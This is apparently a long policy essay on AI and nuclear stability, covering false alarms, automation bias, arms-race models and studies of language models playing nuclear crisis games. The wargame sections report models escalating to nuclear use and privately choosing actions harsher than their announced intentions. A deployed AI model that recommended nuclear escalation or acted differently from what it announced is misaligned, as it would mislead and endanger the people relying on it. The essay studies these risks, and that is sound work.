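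Randomisation also works against any level of intelligence, but only by preventing prediction. If a private coin toss decides where a missile truck goes, no computer can foresee the route, but a satellite can still watch the truck drive it, so the truck needs somewhere to hide. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. An attacker who could not tell which shelters were occupied would have had to hit 23 for every missile. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981.

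Air gaps, which keep a network physically separate from others, offer less certain protection. Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that was not connected to the internet, probably on a USB drive. Fearon admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system. He suggests protecting launch orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Since the cryptography announcement of December 2026, the printed codes look safer. No amount of computing can break a message encrypted with a secret random key that is as long as the message, provided nobody uses the key twice. Launch orders are short enough for this to be practical, although an enemy could still steal the codes or jam the signal.

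Some decoys are harder to identify than others. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so even perfect software could not tell them apart by motion alone, and the warhead can also travel inside a balloon. A dummy truck is easier to identify if no guards or fuel tankers ever visit it.

Other means of delivery would get around even a perfect missile shield. In November 2015, Russian television showed what looked like a secret slide of a nuclear-powered torpedo, now called Poseidon. Geist and Lohn interpret the torpedo as a response to American missile defences and to the threat of a disarming strike. Fearon adds that states could put weapons on the seabed, smuggle them into enemy cities or move submarines into large lakes such as Baikal. Some of these measures would be very dangerous. A government that hid bombs in a rival's cities would have less control over them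 and could start a war if the rival found one.

Many of these responses take years to put in place. That may be soon enough if the attacker also has to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, because the defender can watch them go up. A software breakthrough that works with existing sensors is more dangerous, because the defender might not notice it. AI processing of passive sonar could be such a breakthrough, so Sanchez's finding of only incremental progress is one of the most reassuring results so far. But that finding covers the near term, and Lalwani accepts that a very sudden leap in AI could change the outlook for deterrence.

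### How governments may react to the fear of a first strike

A government that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable may react as if they were. Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that almost works could be even more dangerous than one that works. It could frighten the weaker side but leave it with weapons, which it might feel pressure to use before losing them. AI also makes such mistakes more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

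The simplest response is to build more weapons, but a small rise in the share a government expects to lose can greatly increase the number it needs. Suppose a government wants ten mobile launchers to survive an attack. If it thinks the enemy can destroy 80 per cent of its launchers, it needs 50. At 95 per cent it needs 200, and at 99 per cent it needs 1,000.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that governments may diversify their forces or adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Diversifying is usually safer, because it makes a disarming strike harder without forcing anyone to decide within minutes. Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper to adopt, but it makes survival depend on accurate sensors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, fear that even the impression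 of better tracking could push all the nuclear powers towards launch on warning.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, but acknowledges that there is still too little evidence to test this. If he is right, exaggerated claims about AI could do harm by persuading governments with small arsenals that they will soon lose the ability to retaliate.

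The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading and enlarging their nuclear forces to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. It does not name AI as the cause, so the larger arsenals do not show that AI is already exposing nuclear forces to a first strike.

Fearon considers a planned attack in peacetime unlikely, even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more that in a crisis, each side might attack because it fears the other is about to strike first. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to leave one another's missile submarines alone. Vaddi doubts that the United States would give up the ability to find them, because it would want that ability if a nuclear war began.

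## False alarms and machine advice in nuclear decisions

A government that plans to launch on warning has to decide within minutes, from sensor data alone, whether an attack is real. Warning systems on both sides raised false alarms during the Cold War, and people recognised them in time. AI might prevent some false alarms, but it could also make people less likely to question the rest.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

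On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and other command posts. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None had detected a launch, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

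Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service. Staff watching the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but they could not have detected missiles for several more minutes. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and later described this as a guess with about even odds. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

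*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire if Petrov had reported differently. They might still have waited a few minutes to see whether the radars confirmed the attack.

In 1979 the sensors were working, so the officers could identify the false alarm by checking them directly. In 1983 the satellite system itself was wrong, and Petrov had to rely partly on his expectation that the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles. A program trained only to recognise rocket exhaust would not have treated the small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm.

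### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 periods without one. In a billion periods there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm means a real attack is therefore

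990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1%

If each period is an hour, this system raises about one false alarm a year. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Chance of attack per period | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
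| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Detecting every attack would barely change the probability that a given alarm is real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that probability much more, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

A second sensor helps most. If a radar is as good as the satellite and its errors are independent, an alarm from both means a 99 per cent chance of attack. An AI system that merged the two data streams into one assessment could lose this benefit, because a single software fault could then cause a false alarm on its own.

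The last row of the table shows the most dangerous case. In a crisis, leaders may think an attack is a thousand times more likely than usual, and the same alarm then looks 91 per cent likely to be real. Their estimate of the chance of attack before the alarm is a political judgement, because no sensor measures it. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad.

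The details of an alarm can bring the estimate down again. Suppose only one real attack in twenty would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The probability that the attack is real then falls from 91 per cent to about 50. Petrov's doubts about the number of missiles were therefore good evidence, even though they didn't come from an instrument.

### Why there is little to train on

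No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so an AI system has no real examples to learn from. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) treats this as one of two main technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions. The other is that an enemy could manipulate the data the system receives.

The lack of data is a bigger problem for judging why rockets were launched than for detecting them. Armed forces have recorded thousands of missile tests and space launches, so a program can learn to recognise a rocket and estimate where it is going. It has no comparable record for learning whether the launch of five rockets is an attack, an accident or a mistake. Engineers can simulate attacks, but a simulation contains its designers' guesses about the enemy's plan. In 1979 a simulation was realistic enough to alarm NORAD, but it may not have resembled a real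 Soviet attack.

Low error rates are also hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur in fewer than one hour in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or almost three and a half years. For a rate of one in a million, they would need about 340 years. They can shorten the wait by running new software on old recordings, but the recordings cannot include weapons or deceptions that the enemy has not used.

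### Whether people follow wrong advice

If most alarms are false, safety depends on people being willing to reject them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, would make them less willing. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

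Kahn and her co-authors compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025, while the members of the public were drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. That survey had found that automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot.

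Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. They usually then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation at random to a human analyst or an AI system, and varied whether it was correct and whether its source had undergone extensive testing. The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

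| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate automation bias, because the advice was correct in many of these trials. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

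The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative than they look. The number of trials nearly equals the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

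Training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but the two groups also differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the adjustment for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widespread in between.

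The result is still encouraging for tasks in which an officer can check the machine's answer. Nuclear warning is closer to the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out of this comparison because one identifying feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested source is sensible when aircraft from both sides are common, but with a warning system like the one in the first row of the earlier table, an officer who did so would trust alarms that are false 99 times out of 100.

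### The case for and against AI in warning and planning

Reducing false alarms is the best argument for AI in nuclear warning. A program that recognised reflected sunlight as a cause of false alarms would have helped Petrov. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software compared satellite and radar data in one minute instead of five, a president with ten minutes to decide would gain four minutes. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that autonomous systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They also warned of automation bias and unintended escalation.

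In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 article, which argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of command networks.

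Singer doubts that any government will hand the launch decision to AI. Elected leaders would face a public outcry, and autocrats are even less inclined to give up control. Singer also sees little military need for it, because AI helps armed forces find and strike moving targets quickly in a conventional war, while most nuclear plans cover large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

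The political argument is persuasive for the decision to start a nuclear war but weaker for retaliation, since the Soviet Union automated much of that process with its Perimeter system. The Chinese evidence is also limited, because a government would probably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects out of published requests. Nuclear planners do care about some moving targets, such as missile trucks.

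AI could also affect a launch decision without making it. A president may receive a summary that software wrote, based on a threat assessment that other software produced. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will enter nuclear command systems over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting decisions. Many ordinary military networks also feed into these systems. A government could therefore keep its promise of human control while AI shaped most of what the human knew.

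Singer worries about some of these indirect effects. Leaders may misjudge a rival's AI or believe a deepfake, and new missiles may leave them less time to decide, which Lowther and McGiffin also feared. Leaders who are short of time tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days, but Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

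### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Several researchers have tested what language models recommend in nuclear crises. The best-known study is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but these models already advise human strategists.

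In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical values Payne had assigned to those options, which ran from −95 to 1,000. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to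 15 per cent chance that an accident would move its action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels on the ladder. Each model appears 14 times because a game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
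| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because accidents escalated the lower options it had chosen.

Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies it to nuclear threats, while *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) applies it to tactical nuclear use. Payne's paper reports both results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached the level for tactical use in 95 per cent, which is 20 of the 21 games in each case. Singer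 writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which is wrong because the figure is a share of games, not decisions.

The figure for tactical use may also be slightly too high, because Payne counts every choice valued at 450 or above, and two of the higher options are only threats to destroy cities. By Payne's count, a model made such a threat three times when neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

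Choices at 450 or above made up a fairly small share of all decisions. One of Payne's tables lists 28 such choices after which the game continued. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 decisions, or 11 per cent.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. At the tactical threshold, the figure is 18 per cent in the main text but 14 per cent (four cases out of 28) in an appendix. The difference may be a single case, since five out of 28 is 18 per cent. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. But the paper does not report how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened, so the effect of the threats is unknown.

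The models reduced violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

The models' announcements were often misleading. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

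GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use once in six appearances and never beat another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Payne suggests that training had taught the model restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. However, the deadline games also had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

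### How far the rules produced the results

The rules of the game explain at least part of the lack of concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". On each turn, the side that had escalated further usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright. The models had access to the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint tended to lose territory. The game had no domestic opposition, no allies to consult and no mediator who could offer both sides a way to de-escalate.

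The prompts also gave the models reasons not to concede. In one scenario, the models were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another that backing down would cause allies to defect. The models did not always accept these statements. Claude began one game about an imminent attack by taking no aggressive action, because the intelligence was uncertain.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested stronger incentives to launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last turn of a game that it would always win by launching, against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent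 with the same prompt in Japanese.

In a follow-up test in which the opponent was already losing badly, Touchent gave Claude an English prompt and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. It mentioned moral costs and human lives more often in Japanese, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons carry different associations, but five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

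CSIS and the company Scale AI ran a very different test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the answers in random order. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers on escalation, while threats made up 8 to 22 per cent.

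All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost always launched when doing so guaranteed victory without retaliation, and almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when asked single questions about a crisis. In Payne's longer games, its choices depended heavily on the scenario. This is strong evidence against describing a model as simply hawkish or restrained.

Nuclear use could still be common over a whole crisis, despite the low figure from Jensen and colleagues. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it.

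### Earlier results, replications and a human baseline

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, in which five older models played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, some suddenly, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

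In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can make a model more cautious with a few sentences. But they did not measure the quality of the advice, and a user could presumably prompt the model to give more aggressive advice too.

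In tests by Jensen and colleagues, changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the idea of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

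Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people make the same decisions as the models, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than human players. Comparing models with people would need care, because people also choose nuclear weapons in hypothetical scenarios, as many officials did in the survey by Smetana and colleagues. However, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials and experts who played American wargames between 1958 and 1972 were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

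In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models and national security experts, using a game about a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. This supports Payne's concern, but the evidence comes from older models and a game limited to conventional forces.

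These experiments show how particular models respond to particular instructions, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. Cabinet members disagree with one another, can delay or call the other side, and expect to live with the consequences. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that the King's College simulations offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author is instead building scenarios that draw on human exercises, including one about Taiwan in 2030.

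The games can still be useful for research. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises might escalate. Analysts can run a game thousands of times and look for dangerous moves they had not considered, so varied answers are an advantage.

When a model advises officials in a real crisis, variation in its answers to the same question is a serious defect. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The official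 could then show the president only that answer.

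## Arms races in nuclear weapons and in AI

Because of the security dilemma, a government can start an arms race without wanting a war. If it buys weapons to protect itself, a rival that cannot be sure of its motives may arm in response, and both end up spending more without becoming safer.

### What makes the dilemma worse

In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, for example whether a dollar spent on anti-tank weapons can offset more than a dollar spent on tanks. The other is whether governments can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

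| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell the two apart | Most dangerous: every build-up looks like a threat, and waiting is risky | The dilemma remains, but each side can protect itself at a moderate cost |
| Rivals can tell the two apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may pay | Safest: states can buy protection without alarming anyone |

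Nuclear weapons reversed the usual meaning of "offensive" and "defensive." Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so they were useful mainly for retaliation and gave the other side little reason to fear a first strike. A missile shield over a whole country was more alarming, because a state that could block retaliation could risk attacking. Once submarines made retaliatory forces easy to protect, the side trying to preserve its ability to retaliate had the advantage. Each superpower could also see whether the other was building weapons suited to retaliation or to a first strike.

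Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, as are civilian and military ones. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors checking one would learn secrets about the other. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence.

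### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, they change over time as follows:

*dx/dt* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *l* × *x* − *b* × *y* + *h*

The first term is a country's reaction to its rival's arms. The second is fatigue, the burden of the arms the country already has, which slows its build-up. The last is grievance, which would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival.

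Suppose the two countries are identical, with a grievance of 1, fatigue of 0.6 and a reaction of 0.5. When each has *x* units of arms, each build-up proceeds at a rate of

0.5*x* − 0.6*x* + 1 = 1 − 0.1*x*

This falls to zero at 10 units, where the race settles. If the reaction is 0.7 instead, the rate is 1 + 0.1*x*, which never reaches zero. If both countries start with nothing and time is measured in years, each has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty. In general, the race settles only if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*. Close to that boundary, a small change in the reaction greatly changes the level at which the race settles, from 20 units at a reaction of 0.55 to 100 units at 0.59.

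Richardson did not think a runaway arms race was inevitable. He wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations closely matched the spending of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913, but those years provide only a few data points.

Models of arms races in which each side builds in response to the other fit the Cold War poorly. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 9,000. Over the next two decades the Soviet stockpile grew about fivefold, to an estimated peak of 40,000 to 45,000 in 1986, while the American one shrank by a quarter. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said of the Soviets in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Statistical studies of military budgets generally found that each superpower's spending followed its own previous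 spending more closely than its rival's.

Warhead totals don't show some of the ways the two sides reacted to each other. While the United States was scrapping old battlefield and air-defence weapons, it put several warheads on each of its newer missiles, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to build missile defences. A model that represents each side's arsenal as a single number cannot show this reaction, and it also assumes that each government knows what the other has.

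### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union tested one first, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles two or three years after fielding its first ten. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

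The missile gap favoured the United States. American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four.

By then Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, and the government did not reverse the build-up when the estimate, which Khrushchev's own boasts had encouraged, proved false. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The American lead then alarmed Soviet leaders. Historians commonly list the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962. The mistaken estimate therefore contributed to the American build-up and perhaps to the Cuban missile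 crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

### A ceiling that both sides overshot

Second-strike logic gave both countries a reason to stop building. McNamara's analysts found that delivering more than about 400 one-megaton warheads would add little damage. If 12 per cent of a country's warheads survived an attack and reached their targets, as in the earlier illustration of a retaliatory force, it would need about 3,300 in all. That number rises only if the enemy gets better at destroying the force or intercepting what is left, not just because the enemy builds more warheads.

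The American peak was more than nine times as high. Many of those warheads were small weapons for use on battlefields, at sea or against bombers, and had little to do with retaliation against cities. Others were for counterforce attacks, a policy that made every new Soviet silo another target. Planners also wanted extra warheads to overcome Soviet defences that might never work, and each of the armed services wanted nuclear weapons of its own. The long-range arsenals stopped growing only after governments supplemented deterrence with treaties.

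### Whether AI competition is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre rejected the term "arms race" for AI competition. Rivals in an arms race build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and Scharre found that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. He still worried that competition would push armed forces to field systems without enough testing. Most scholars in Hatz's review also avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. But several accept that a broad technology race can contain an arms race in military applications.

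The evidence for that narrower race is much stronger than it was in 2021. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own budget line. Armed forces have also moved from trials to large-scale use, with Maven in Iran and AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine fit the definition best, because each adapts to the other within months. Jamming, for example, led to drones that steer themselves to the target. It is less clear that the United States is in such a race. The request was little more than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's total, and even a large budget would not show that the United States was reacting to China. Military budgets also exclude most of the money behind general-purpose models, which comes from private companies.

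A race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is harder to establish. American politicians talk as if there is one. A congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first, judging by its public statements and behaviour. It also notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would hardly do. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, and the paper compares them with earlier groups that had inside information and a financial interest in exaggerating foreign threats.

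The missile gap makes that comparison hard to dismiss. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide, and satellites can't count AI systems the way they could count missile launch pads. The belief that there is a race could also become true if China responds to it.

### Why AI has no obvious ceiling

A nuclear power could estimate how many warheads it needed to deter an attack, but nobody knows how capable an AI model would have to be to win an AI race. Supporters of racing believe a country can win by gaining what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. The capability this requires depends on what rivals have. Fearon argues that even superintelligence would leave countries vulnerable to nuclear attack, which implies that such a lead may be impossible.

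A country that leads in AI may also be able to use its models to extend that lead, because models now do some of the work of building their successors, which warheads never did. In Richardson's equations, this would add a term that rises with a country's own level. If the term is 0.2 for each unit, it reduces the effective fatigue from 0.6 to 0.4. That is below the reaction of 0.5, so the race that previously settled at 10 units now grows without limit. Limited supplies of chips and electricity would eventually slow the growth, but perhaps not before one country had moved far ahead.

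Haste can also make the technology more dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in Kreps and colleagues that companies sometimes held new models back for many months around 2023. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Nuclear programmes also took risks with safety, but an accident with one bomb would have been a local disaster, while an AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, including the one that built it.

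### What the models say about close rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

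Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It then gets about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ* / *e*, or full safety if the lead is larger than *e*.

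| Leader's advantage (*Δ*) | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Races between close rivals are the most dangerous because the leader can be overtaken if it is very cautious. Knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. When capabilities are public, teams that discover they are close take greater risks. At low enmity, though, the risk can be lower when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

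*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. Whether a closer race is more dangerous then depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker side is. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker side does not use a risky technology until it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the weaker side is not far behind, it cuts corners on safety to win, and the danger falls once it draws level. Safety research can also backfire in the model, because making a technology somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have considered too risky.

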